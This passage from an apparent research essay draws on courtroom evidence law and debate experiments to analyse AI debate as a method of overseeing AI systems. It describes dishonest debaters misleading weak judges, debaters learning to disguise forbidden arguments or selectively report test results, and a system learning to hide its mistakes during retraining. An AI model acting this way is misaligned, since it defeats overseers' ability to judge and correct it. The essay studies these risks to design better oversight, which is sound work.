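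Courts need a burden of proof because they must decide even when the evidence is inconclusive. A debate can end in "nobody can tell" if one side argues for it. Irving and colleagues want debate judges to reward a system that admits ignorance and successfully defends that admission. In the holiday example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that the traveller thinks no advantage of Alaska offsets.

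They also give a version in which the claim of ignorance is easy to check. Two systems, Alice and Bob, debate who would win a certain board game, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice, whose side is losing, says that the game is too long to settle in 100 moves. They then play the game, with Alice trying to delay and Bob trying to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her claim. If he doesn't, she has shown that the outcome depends on moves beyond the 100 allowed.

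Debaters may find it too easy to win by raising doubt, and debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nothing can be known. Irving and colleagues note that a developer would notice if this happened constantly, but might miss individual questions where Alice should admit ignorance and Bob cannot argue convincingly that she should. Outside games, whether a claim of ignorance succeeds depends on how much doubt the debate judge will tolerate, so the judge still applies an unstated standard of proof. The surveys of judges and jurors suggest that people will differ widely on this standard unless someone gives them a figure.

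### Probability reports

Debate judges can avoid some of these problems by reporting a probability instead of choosing a winner. The developer can then use a threshold of 0.5 for one purpose and 0.91 for another without asking anyone to judge the debate again. Researchers can also calculate what share of true claims and what share of false claims would be accepted at each threshold, which measures how well judges tell the two apart much better than a single set of verdicts does.

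On questions with known answers, a developer can reward honest reports with the squared penalty that favoured recording 0.501 in the rodeo case. If a debate judge believes a claim with probability *p* and reports *q*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

This is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so the judge does best by reporting what they believe. The reward cannot make that belief accurate.

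The judge's reports can also change how the debaters play. Irving and colleagues observe that a Go player who is behind will take gambles that lower the expected score but raise the chance of winning. A debater who is behind may gamble on a misleading argument. They suggest that the judge give one system a score between −1 and 1 and the other system the opposite score. A probability report can supply this score.

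For example, suppose the debate judge gives Bob's answer a probability of 0.3. A bluff has a 20% chance of raising this to 0.6 and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.1. If only winning counts, Bob should bluff, since otherwise he is certain to lose. If his reward rises with the reported probability, he should not, because the bluff lowers the average probability from 0.3 to 0.2. Graded scores remove the reason for gambles like this one, but not for misleading arguments that raise the judge's probability on average.

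A standard of proof applies to the fact-finder's certainty, not to a witness's. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a 2004 case in Washington, D.C., in which a robbery victim rated her certainty about a suspect at "seven or eight" out of ten. Her testimony was the only evidence against him. The appeal court overturned the finding of guilt by two votes to one, partly because the judges surveyed around 1970 had set the threshold for proof beyond a reasonable doubt higher than that. But a witness's certainty is only one input to the fact-finder's, and it can be too high or too low. Likewise, when a debater claims to be 95% confident, the debate judge has to assess that claim rather than adopt the figure.

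### A burden on claims of safety

In AI debate, the strongest candidate for carrying a burden of proof is the claim that some action is safe. The nearest legal parallel is a decision about future conduct, such as whether to approve a drug, license a nuclear plant or allow a merger. Kaplow treats these decisions separately because, in the pure case, they involve no past behaviour to deter. The threshold formula then works much as it does for a doctor choosing a treatment, as long as it includes the benefits lost by refusing. If the net harm from releasing a dangerous system would be 50 times the net benefit from releasing a safe one, the company should release only when the probability of safety is above 50/51, or about 0.98.

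There are clear advantages to requiring the side that claims a model is safe to prove it. If the debate is inconclusive, the weights stay private, a decision that can be reversed later. The rule also encourages developers who want to publish the weights to run tests that outsiders cannot. This incentive comes from what lawyers call the production burden, the amount of evidence a party must present to avoid losing by default.

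But it is not always obvious which side is claiming safety. Delaying a repair to a hospital's software, for example, may be more dangerous than making it. Refusing proposals also has a downside, which grows when debate judges are bad at telling safe proposals from unsafe ones. With a *d′* of 1 and a ten-to-one threshold, judges would approve only 18 of 500 safe proposals, and a developer could do nearly as well by refusing everything without holding a debate.

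A burden of proof inside the game could also damage training. If the system arguing against release wins whenever it leaves the debate judge in some doubt, training rewards it for raising doubts whether or not it has found a danger, and its opponent has to answer every one. That would undo much of the benefit of a game in which both systems do best by being right.

It therefore seems better to keep the debate symmetric, ask the debate judge for a probability, and apply the 0.98 threshold only when deciding what to do. This works only if a report of 0.98 is more reliable than the confidence ratings in the detective debates. The company would need to check that claims rated at 0.98 turn out to be true about 98% of the time. To distinguish 98% from 95%, it would need a couple of hundred such claims with known answers, on questions similar to the one it has to decide.

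## Rules that keep evidence from the fact-finder

A debate judge whose reported probabilities of 0.98 are reliable when debaters stick to well-sourced arguments may be much less reliable when debaters can say anything. Court research has mostly studied something closer to the first situation, because trial judges control what evidence the fact-finder hears. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern this in US federal courts, and most states have similar rules. Relevant evidence is admissible by default, and most of the rules are exceptions to that default. Evidence is relevant if it makes a disputed fact even slightly more or less probable.

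### Four exclusion rules

| Rule | What it keeps out | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 403 | Relevant evidence, when risks such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value | A demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, with nothing to suggest that the messages in this case are fake |
| 404 | Evidence of a person's character, when a party offers it to show that the person acted in line with it | A past burglary, as a sign that the defendant is the sort of person who burgles houses |
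| 802 | Hearsay, meaning a statement from outside the trial that a party offers as proof that the statement is true | A neighbour's testimony that her sister told her she saw the defendant leave the house |
| 702 | Expert testimony without sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case | A doctor's opinion that a drug caused a birth defect, reached by a method that nobody has tested |

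The usual reason for excluding hearsay is that the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the original statement, who may have been joking or mistaken. The rule has many exceptions. Similarly, a past conviction that cannot be used to show bad character may still be admitted to show that a witness is untruthful.

Rule 702 gives trial judges the hardest job. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable. It suggested they consider whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists reviewed the work before publication, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether any standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. These are now called the Daubert criteria.

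### Rules with other purposes

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) write in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* that "Trials search for truth by excluding certain truths." They distinguish rules meant to make fact-finding more accurate, such as Rule 403, from rules that serve some other policy regardless of their effect on accuracy. The privilege that protects conversations between lawyers and clients is of the second kind. A client's admission to her lawyer may be the best evidence in the case, but clients would stop confiding in lawyers if courts could use what they said.

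Some rules exclude evidence both because it may prove little and because excluding it serves another purpose. For example, courts exclude settlement offers partly because an offer may show only that someone wants to end the dispute, and partly to encourage people to settle.

A developer has no reason to copy court rules that exclude evidence to serve policies other than accuracy. It may have policies of its own, such as keeping personal data or weapon-making instructions from debate judges. Such a rule, like lawyer-client privilege, could be worth having even though it might make verdicts less accurate.

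### Accuracy on filtered evidence

Excluding relevant evidence improves accuracy only if the fact-finder would misread it badly enough. Suppose the other evidence makes it 20% likely that a defendant committed a burglary, and an earlier conviction should double the odds, so the right answer is 33%. A juror who never hears of the conviction stays at 20%, 13 points too low. A juror who hears of it and multiplies the odds by ten reaches 71%, 38 points too high, so exclusion helps. But a juror who multiplies the odds by three reaches 43%, only 10 points too high, so exclusion makes that juror less accurate.

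The case for an exclusion rule therefore depends on how strongly people overreact to the evidence, which may differ between jurors and debate judges. It also depends on whether an opponent can correct the overreaction by explaining how little the conviction shows.

Real judges and juries decide cases on filtered evidence, so research on their performance shows only how well they do with such evidence. If researchers somehow established that juries are right 80% of the time, the figure would describe people who had heard little hearsay, few attacks on character and only the experts a trial judge had allowed. Lawyers also leave out much of what they expect the judge to reject. A debate without such filters fails the condition that the person deciding sees similar material. Debate judges might do worse than juries because more of what they read is misleading, or better because they see true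 and useful facts that a court would have excluded for policy reasons.

These rules also complicate comparisons between judges and juries. Wistrich and colleagues note that judges often apply the rules more loosely when they decide the facts themselves, on the theory that a professional can be trusted with riskier evidence. And a trial judge who keeps a confession from the jury still knows about it. This may be one reason the judges in the study of judge-jury agreement would have convicted more often than the juries did.

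### Ignoring evidence after hearing it

Jurors sometimes learn of evidence that the rules exclude, because a witness blurts it out or a juror reads about the case in a newspaper. The trial judge then tells the jury to disregard it. Appeal courts generally presume that jurors follow this instruction, but the American judge Learned Hand thought that doing so required a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers.

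In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Nancy Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured. A small but consistent effect remained after jurors were told to ignore the evidence, whether it favoured the prosecution or the defence.

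Jurors may comply better with an instruction to disregard evidence when the trial judge explains why it is inadmissible. When the evidence was against the defendant, however, instructions worked less well if the judge explained that it had been obtained illegally. That makes some sense if jurors are trying to find out what happened, since an illegal search can still turn up the real murder weapon.

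Many courts assume that professional judges can do what jurors cannot. Wistrich and colleagues tested this with hypothetical cases, comparing judges who learned of inadmissible information with judges who did not. Five kinds of information affected the judges' decisions:

- what a party had demanded in settlement talks
- a privileged conversation between a lawyer and a client
- the sexual history of a woman who said she had been raped
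- the past convictions of a person bringing a lawsuit
- facts that the government had promised not to use at sentencing

The inadmissible information influenced the judges even when the researchers reminded them that it was inadmissible, and even when the judges had ruled it out themselves.

There were two exceptions. The judges managed to ignore what a search had found when they decided whether the police had good enough grounds for it. They also managed to ignore a statement that the police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer. A legal blog post, *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), reports that 20.7% of the judges who knew about the statement convicted, compared with 17.7% of those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

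Both exceptions concern police conduct and a suspect's constitutional rights. Criminal judges often decide such questions, so practice with one specific kind of exclusion may help where general judicial experience does not. This explanation would fit the patent results, but the experiments were not designed to test it.

Developers would therefore be unwise to rely on telling debate judges to ignore an argument they have already read. The leftover effect may be tolerable in a courtroom, where a lawyer can exploit it only occasionally, but training reinforces anything that raises a debater's chance of winning, even slightly. Developers should also settle objections out of the judge's sight, because Steblay and colleagues found that evidence had more influence if a lawyer had objected to it and lost.

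### Trial judges as screeners

Stopping bad evidence before the fact-finder hears it avoids this problem, but somebody has to recognise the bad evidence. In *Asking the Gatekeepers*, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 American state trial judges about the Daubert criteria. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role in screening expert evidence, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% of error rates.

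Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) tested whether judges notice a flawed study. They gave 144 Florida judges a description of a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist wanted to testify about an experiment. In some versions the experiment was sound, and in others it had a flaw such as a missing control group. They also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published it. Neither the experiment's quality nor its publication had a detectable effect on whether the judges would let the jury hear the psychologist.

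Both studies are more than twenty years old, and judges may have learned more science since. Lawyers in a real hearing would also usually point out a missing control group. But more recent evidence suggests that screening is still uneven. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, describes two failures. The rule makers amended Rule 702 in 2023 partly because many courts had been leaving questions about an expert's reliability to the jury. The committee now wants to tighten Rule 609, on using past convictions to discredit a witness, because many courts have misapplied it by letting juries hear about convictions for crimes similar to the one being tried. Jurors can easily mistake such convictions for proof of guilt.

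Appeal courts rarely reverse a verdict because the trial judge wrongly let evidence in or kept it out. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count by the law professor Margaret Berger, who found 30 such reversals in 1990, when federal trial courts were holding about 20,000 trials a year. In 16 of these cases the judge had wrongly let evidence in, and in 14 the judge had wrongly kept it out. Trial judges may rarely make such errors, or appeal courts may excuse most of them as harmless.

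### Proposed Rule 707

Courts now have to screen the output of AI systems too. An expert witness who relies on an AI tool must show under Rule 702 that the tool is reliable, but it is less clear what a non-expert witness must show. In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no rule squarely prevents, for example, a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

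Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to machine output that a party offers without an expert. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, and took public comments from August 2025 to February 2026. The American Association for Justice objected that the rule could cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts already admit routinely. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department argued that existing rules were enough. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that unexamined AI evidence was already reaching courts, especially in criminal cases.

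In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of everything "machine-generated". Under the new draft, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and would have to notify the other side in advance. The committee did not publish this draft for comment and chose to consult technical experts first. The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October and had trouble separating AI output from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 is therefore not in force, and it could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*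 (2026).

Bellin would instead treat an AI system's statements as hearsay, with the usual exceptions. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not fit, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. In an AI debate, however, each system can question the other at any point, so the reason for excluding hearsay is weaker for a debater's own claims than for claims it cites from people and documents.

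One part of the redraft could be directly useful to debate researchers because it lets a screener who cannot follow a method rely partly on the method's track record. Furman writes in the draft note that the court should usually exclude an AI system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But the party offering the result may overcome this with an expert who explains the system's training and with tests that show a low error rate on similar problems.

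### Screening in an AI debate

O'Keefe's proposal, to train debaters away from certain arguments or have a mediator screen them out, needs a list of arguments to forbid. Some of the court rules have fairly obvious counterparts:

- Rule 404 would stop a debater from arguing that its opponent lost earlier debates. If both debaters are copies of one model, that record says nothing about which of them is right this time.
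- Rule 802 would stop a debater from claiming that "experts agree" without a source that the opponent can examine.
- Rule 403 would stop a debater from arguing that studies in general are often wrong, unless it can say what is wrong with the study in question.
- Rule 702 would stop a debater from relying on a method unless it can show how often the method gives the right answer.

Training debaters to avoid an argument works only if the developer catches it often enough. Suppose a system gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A forbidden argument raises its chance of winning by 10 points if nobody catches it, and by 3 points if somebody does and tells the debate judge to ignore it. If the developer catches a share *c* of these arguments and fines the system *F* each time, the average gain from using one is

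*c*(0.03 − *F*) + (1 − *c*)(0.10)

If the developer catches half of the forbidden arguments, a penalty above 0.13 is enough to make a debater worse off for using one. If the developer catches only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 0.93, which is almost the whole value of a win. With penalties that large, an honest debater would lose a lot whenever the developer penalized it by mistake, so it might learn to avoid sound arguments that resemble forbidden ones. Training might also teach debaters to disguise forbidden arguments rather than give them up.

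A mediator has to be good at spotting bad arguments, though it doesn't need a fine. Like the debate judge, it knows less than the debaters. Suppose it reads 100 misleading arguments and 100 sound ones, and tells them apart as well as the neutral fact-finder with a *d′* of 1. It removes 69 of the misleading arguments but also 31 of the sound ones. This is probably a good trade if its mistakes are unrelated to the debate judge's. But if the same things fool both of them, the 31 misleading arguments that get through are the ones most likely to convince the debate judge, and many of the 69 it removed would have failed anyway. A stronger AI mediator might catch more, but like an AI magistrate, it would already have to be honest.

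A weak mediator is better suited to applying the counterparts of Rules 404 and 802 than those of Rules 403 and 702. It can apply the first pair largely by recognising a type of statement, such as an attack on the opponent's record or a claim without a source. To apply the second pair, it must weigh how much an argument is worth, which the Florida judges had trouble doing.

It is also unclear whether the court rules ever made verdicts more accurate. A commenter on O'Keefe's proposal questioned whether the rules had evolved toward truth. The commenter suggested that they might have evolved to serve the legal system's other purposes, or that the people who changed them might have been wrong about which evidence misleads. O'Keefe answered that truth-seeking is the rules' stated goal, that the low bar for relevance fits that goal, and that courts interpret exceptions such as privilege narrowly.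 He thought the legal system mostly pursues its other aims outside the evidence rules, for example through time limits on lawsuits.

A rule's stated goal is weak evidence that the rule achieves it. The committee drew its reasons for tightening Rule 609 from court decisions, and those reasons included protecting defendants' freedom to testify as well as preventing prejudice. Furman doesn't mention anyone measuring whether verdicts would become more accurate.

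Lawyers have often attributed the exclusion rules to distrust of juries. If that is the whole explanation, the rules may suit debate judges poorly, since a developer has selected and trained them. In *On the Supposed Jury-Dependence of Evidence Law* (2006), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that the rules depend on juries less than lawyers suppose, partly because professional judges share many of jurors' weaknesses. The experiments by Wistrich and colleagues support his claim about judges' weaknesses, but they do not show that the rules are the right remedy. The hearsay rule or the character rule could still exclude more good evidence than bad.

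Debate researchers can test the effect of excluding evidence far more easily than courts can. They could run debates on questions with known answers, with and without a rule against attacks on the opponent's record, and compare how many verdicts are right. They should train the debaters under each version first, because debaters that have never had a reason to get around the rule will make it look more effective than it is.

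### Filters that need no judgement

A program can check that a debater's quotations appear in the source. It can also enforce a word limit, redo a calculation or run code. These filters work without interpreting the argument, so a more capable debater cannot get past them by being more persuasive.

Quotation checks also catch much less than a good mediator would. An exact quotation can still mislead if it omits a retraction in the next sentence. Federal Rule 106 addresses this by letting the other side introduce the rest of a document, and in a debate the opponent can quote the missing sentence. Neither quotation checks nor the evidence rules would reliably stop the jargon and false choices that Liu and colleagues tested in the detective debates.

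A mechanical check is still the safer starting point for a developer. It makes few mistakes within its narrow task, and it gives debaters no reason to study a mediator's weaknesses. But checking a quotation requires a source that both debaters accept as genuine, and many questions that developers would want debated have no such source.

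## The fixed factual record

Both sides in a trial work from the same record, the body of evidence on which the court decides the case. The parties build it before and during the trial, and very little can be added afterward. Because judges and jurors decide cases on a fixed record, research findings about them may depend on it.

### How a court makes and closes the record

Before an American civil trial, each side must disclose the witnesses and documents it may use. It must also hand over other relevant material that the opponent asks for, unless a privilege protects it. Lawyers can question witnesses under oath before the trial. A party that holds back a document it should have disclosed usually can't use it later. Disclosure is narrower in criminal cases, although prosecutors must turn over important evidence that favours the defendant.

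Witnesses at trial swear to tell the truth and risk prosecution for perjury if they lie. The other side's lawyer then cross-examines them. Jurors may not look things up or visit the scene on their own. Once both sides have finished presenting evidence, the judge rarely admits more.

An appeal court works only from the transcript and the exhibits. A party who finds new evidence normally has to return to the trial court and explain why a reasonable search would not have found it in time.

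These rules can't stop a skilled liar, but they make lying risky and give each side a chance to answer what the other presents. They also can't make the record complete. If nobody knew about a security camera across the street, its footage won't be in the record, and a verdict that follows from the record can still be wrong about what happened.

### Rivals who can withhold but not lie

Lawyers often assume that two opposing sides will bring out everything that matters. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this is true. It assumes that the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold facts but not fake them. Economists call such situations persuasion games. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) applies the same idea to sellers who choose what to tell buyers.

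A hypothetical case shows how competition can help. A farmer sues a factory for polluting ten wells. A laboratory has tested each well and issued a certificate that nobody can forge. The right award is $10,000 for each polluted well, and four are polluted, so the farmer should get $40,000. Both sides hold all ten certificates. The trial judge naively assumes that any wells left unmentioned are like the ones the two sides mention.

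| Who presents evidence | Certificates the judge sees | Award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the factory | 6 clean | $0 |
| Only the farmer | 4 polluted | $100,000 |
| Both | 6 clean, 4 polluted | $40,000 |

With both sides present, the judge gets the right answer without any special skill. If the judge is about to award less than $40,000, there must be a polluted certificate that the judge hasn't seen, and the farmer gains by showing it. If the judge is about to award more, the factory has a clean certificate to show.

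A more sophisticated judge, one who can work out why a party is silent, could reach the same answer with only the factory in court. A judge who knows that ten certificates exist, and that the factory would show every clean one, can infer that the four missing wells are polluted. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is both sophisticated in this way and well informed. A sophisticated judge who thinks the laboratory tested only six wells would still award nothing. The farmer's presence makes up for both a lack of suspicion and a lack of information.

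Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, reached a similar result for juries. In their idealised model, evidence costs money to produce, and each side shows only part of what it finds. The jury starts out biased and treats this selection as a random sample, but it still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence. Froeb and Kobayashi suggest that criticisms of juries for bias or crude reasoning may therefore be overstated.

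Both results are mathematical, and neither measures what happens in real courts. But they give a reason for caution in applying court research to AI debates. If a court study found that sophisticated fact-finders did no better than others, this might be because two well-informed opponents with verifiable evidence had already brought out the relevant facts. The finding would then have little bearing on a debate without such evidence.

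### What the result depends on

Milgrom and Roberts warn that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or badly informed. It can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker aims to serve the parties' welfare.

A variation on the wells case shows why opposed interests matter. Suppose an eleventh certificate proves that the farmer and the factory both polluted a neighbour's well. Neither wants the court to see it, so it stays hidden. Similarly, if debaters are assigned sides and both answers are wrong, neither gains by admitting it, so the problem can stay hidden from the judge.

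The parties also need the same information. If the farmer never received the four bad certificates, the court decides the case on the factory's six clean ones. Disclosure rules exist partly to prevent this. AI debate has an advantage here because a developer can give two copies of the same model the same files.

Verification is harder to replace. If anyone can forge a certificate, the factory will produce ten that show no pollution and the farmer will produce ten that show pollution. The naive judge then has two complete but contradictory stories and no reason to prefer either.

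Finally, the judge has to understand the evidence. Suppose each certificate gives only the concentration of an unfamiliar solvent. All ten may be genuine, and the judge may see them all, but the judge can't tell which wells are polluted. The parties would have to explain the figures, and nobody can certify an explanation the way a laboratory certifies a measurement. Obfuscated arguments are an extreme version of this problem, because even the debaters can't find the flaw.

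### Debates about a hidden text

The best-known debate experiments, in which debaters quote from a story that the debate judge can't read, meet most of these requirements. Both debaters have the whole story, and software checks their quotations. The story is like the file that the parties exchange before a trial, and the quotations are like the exhibits they choose to show the jury.

In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, the stories averaged about 28,000 characters. Each turn allowed 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round lowered their score. Without that penalty, they could have waited until the debaters had quoted most of the story. In 91% of the debates, the judges began with little idea of the answer, giving each option a probability between 45% and 55%.

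Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the debaters. For the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive one. The debates lasted three rounds and could total at most 900 words. Software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations. Another group of judges saw only the question and the two answers.

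| Debaters and judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge has the full text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human debaters, human judges (2023) | Not measured | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, human judges (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (from earlier readers) |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, AI judge (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The mistakes fit the theory quite well. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than a pair of debaters did, so the judges had enough genuine evidence but lacked the evidence that the consultant preferred to leave out.

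In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence. The theory rules out this mistake by assuming that a party will find and show any fact that helps it. Better debaters should make the mistake less often. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. But picking the best of 16 arguments selects for persuasiveness much less strongly than training on a very large number of verdicts, so the trend may not continue under such training.

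The stories are also more complete than a trial record. For a question about a science fiction story, there are no facts outside the text, but a court record contains only what the parties managed to find out about a real event. A juror who remembered every exhibit might therefore still not know all the facts.

Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations mattered. When the debaters could make arguments but not quote, an AI judge was less accurate, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When the debaters could only quote, the judge was more accurate than with both quotations and arguments, so adding arguments to the quotations helped the wrong side on balance.

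### When the debate judge can see the material

If these debates help mainly because someone finds the right passage, they should help less when judges can read the text themselves. There were early signs of this in two experiments described by Michael and colleagues, which gave human judges 90 seconds with the story and then one or two rounds of debate. The debates did not significantly improve accuracy, perhaps because the judges had learned as much by skimming.

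Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and models of equal or lower ability as judges. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

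When an article was hidden from the judge, debate did better than having the judge answer unaided, but not better than giving the judge the article. On tasks without a hidden article, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage over answering alone, or none. Debate beat consultancy throughout, though consultancy is a weak baseline. The researchers said that strong evidence for debate would have been a clear win over the unaided judge, and perhaps even a match for the judge with the article, and that they saw neither. They also suggested not giving up on debate, because developers tune models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task.

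None of these studies measures exactly how much of the gain comes from retrieval, meaning finding and showing the relevant evidence, but the figures for Khan and colleagues' human judges give a rough idea. Debate raised their accuracy by 28 points, from 60% to 88%. Consultancy, which also supplies quotations, accounts for 18 of those points. The other 10 required an opponent, but the opponent may have helped mainly by quoting what a consultant would have left out. For the AI judge, quotations alone worked better than the full debate, so retrieval could explain the whole gain.

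Most of debate's advantage over no help in these experiments probably comes from retrieval. That is still useful, because a supervisor who can't read a million pages of an AI system's work needs someone to point to the right one. But these results don't show that debate helps people evaluate an argument when the evidence is already in front of them. Carro and colleagues did find a gain for human judges when there was no hidden text, though their debaters presumably knew many facts that the judges didn't.

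### When the critic knows better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a more specific account of when debate works on visible material. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, was then free to agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was right. The study compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

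The researchers measured success with macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. The F1 score for each kind is 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of solutions of that kind that the judge labels correctly, *FN* is the number it misses, and *FP* is the number of solutions of the other kind that it mistakenly gives that label. A judge can't score well on this measure by approving everything. If 80 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who always says "right" is 80% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 44%.

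| Debater and judge | Was the critic better than the judge alone? | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Yes | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | Yes | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | Yes | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
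| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | No | +1.4 points, not significant | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | About equal | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge alone at recognising right and wrong solutions. It made no detectable difference in the other two. The last column shows how often the judge worked something out for itself, counting only correct verdicts. In the two pairings without a gain, the judges checked less when a critic was present and tended to summarise the critic's claims.

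The critic's ability and the judge's checking rose and fell together, so the study can't show which matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. The range in the first row reflects two different sets of instructions to the judge, which suggests that the size of the gain is sensitive to how the judge is instructed.

Both might be necessary because a critic who knows no more than the judge has nothing to add. A critic who knows more can point to an input that makes the program fail, but a judge who doesn't try that input has to take the critic's word for it. In the three successful pairings, the judges' scores came within three points of the critic's, so the judge got nearly everything the critic had to offer but could not do much better than the critic. That is fine when the critic is trying to be right. The study did not train critics to win, and a critic trained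 to win might use its greater knowledge differently.

In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate, so later rebuttals added almost nothing. For code and puzzles, a single independent critique may be enough to label an answer, although the researchers did not test whether longer debates help in training.

A juror can reread a contract but usually can't repeat a laboratory test. Most of the time, jurors have to decide whom to believe. Court research on how people weigh testimony is therefore much more relevant to a debate judge who can't check the claims than to one who can run the disputed code.

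### Questions with no record

For some of the questions that matter most to developers, debaters have no text to quote and a program can't check the answer. Suppose a company wants to retrain an AI system on examples of the system's mistakes. Alice argues that the plan is safe, and Bob argues that the system will learn to hide its mistakes instead of avoiding them. Neither can point to a passage that settles the dispute, because the evidence doesn't exist yet.

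The debaters could create new evidence by retraining a small copy and looking for hidden mistakes. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters may eventually propose real experiments for judges to perform. Khan and colleagues expect debates on mathematics or physics to need simulators or experimental data. American courts have little room for producing evidence this way during a trial. If nobody ran the decisive test beforehand, the fact-finder usually has to apply the burden of proof to the evidence available.

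Freedom to order a test can be very valuable. Suppose the debate judge gives the plan a 50% chance of being safe, and the small copy passes the test 95% of the time if the plan is safe and 40% of the time if it isn't. A pass multiplies the odds of safety by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, which raises the probability to 70%. A failure lowers it to 8%. The judge would need five independent passes to reach the 98% threshold for releasing a system. Five runs of the same test wouldn't be independent if they all missed the same kind of hidden mistake.

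Debaters who produce their own evidence can also choose which results to report. If Bob runs 20 independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, he has a 64% chance of getting at least one false alarm. He can then show the judge only that result. Froeb and Kobayashi's result gives some hope, since Alice can run tests too. But Alice may not know what Bob tried, and the judge may not know how to compare two sets of selected results. A developer could solve much of this by logging every test automatically and giving both debaters the log. This would serve the same purpose as disclosure in court, and a machine could enforce it more reliably than lawyers can.

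### When a few checks make verdicts worse

Giving debate judges more freedom does not always help. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Letting judges check claims might help more, because it would give them evidence rather than mostly more argument from the debaters.

A small experiment in 2026 found that a few of them could do harm. The experimenter used page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could see the description, debated each question three times. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one, Llama 3 8B. It couldn't see the description, but it could ask another model whether the description supported a particular claim. That model was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

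| Checks allowed | Dishonest side won, 70B judge | Dishonest side won, 8B judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

With one or two checks, the larger judge was fooled more than four times as often as with none. For the smaller judge, chance could explain the increases at one and five checks. The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. If the true error rate were still 1.9%, there would be no errors in 39 debates nearly half the time, so this result doesn't show that 20 checks are better than none.

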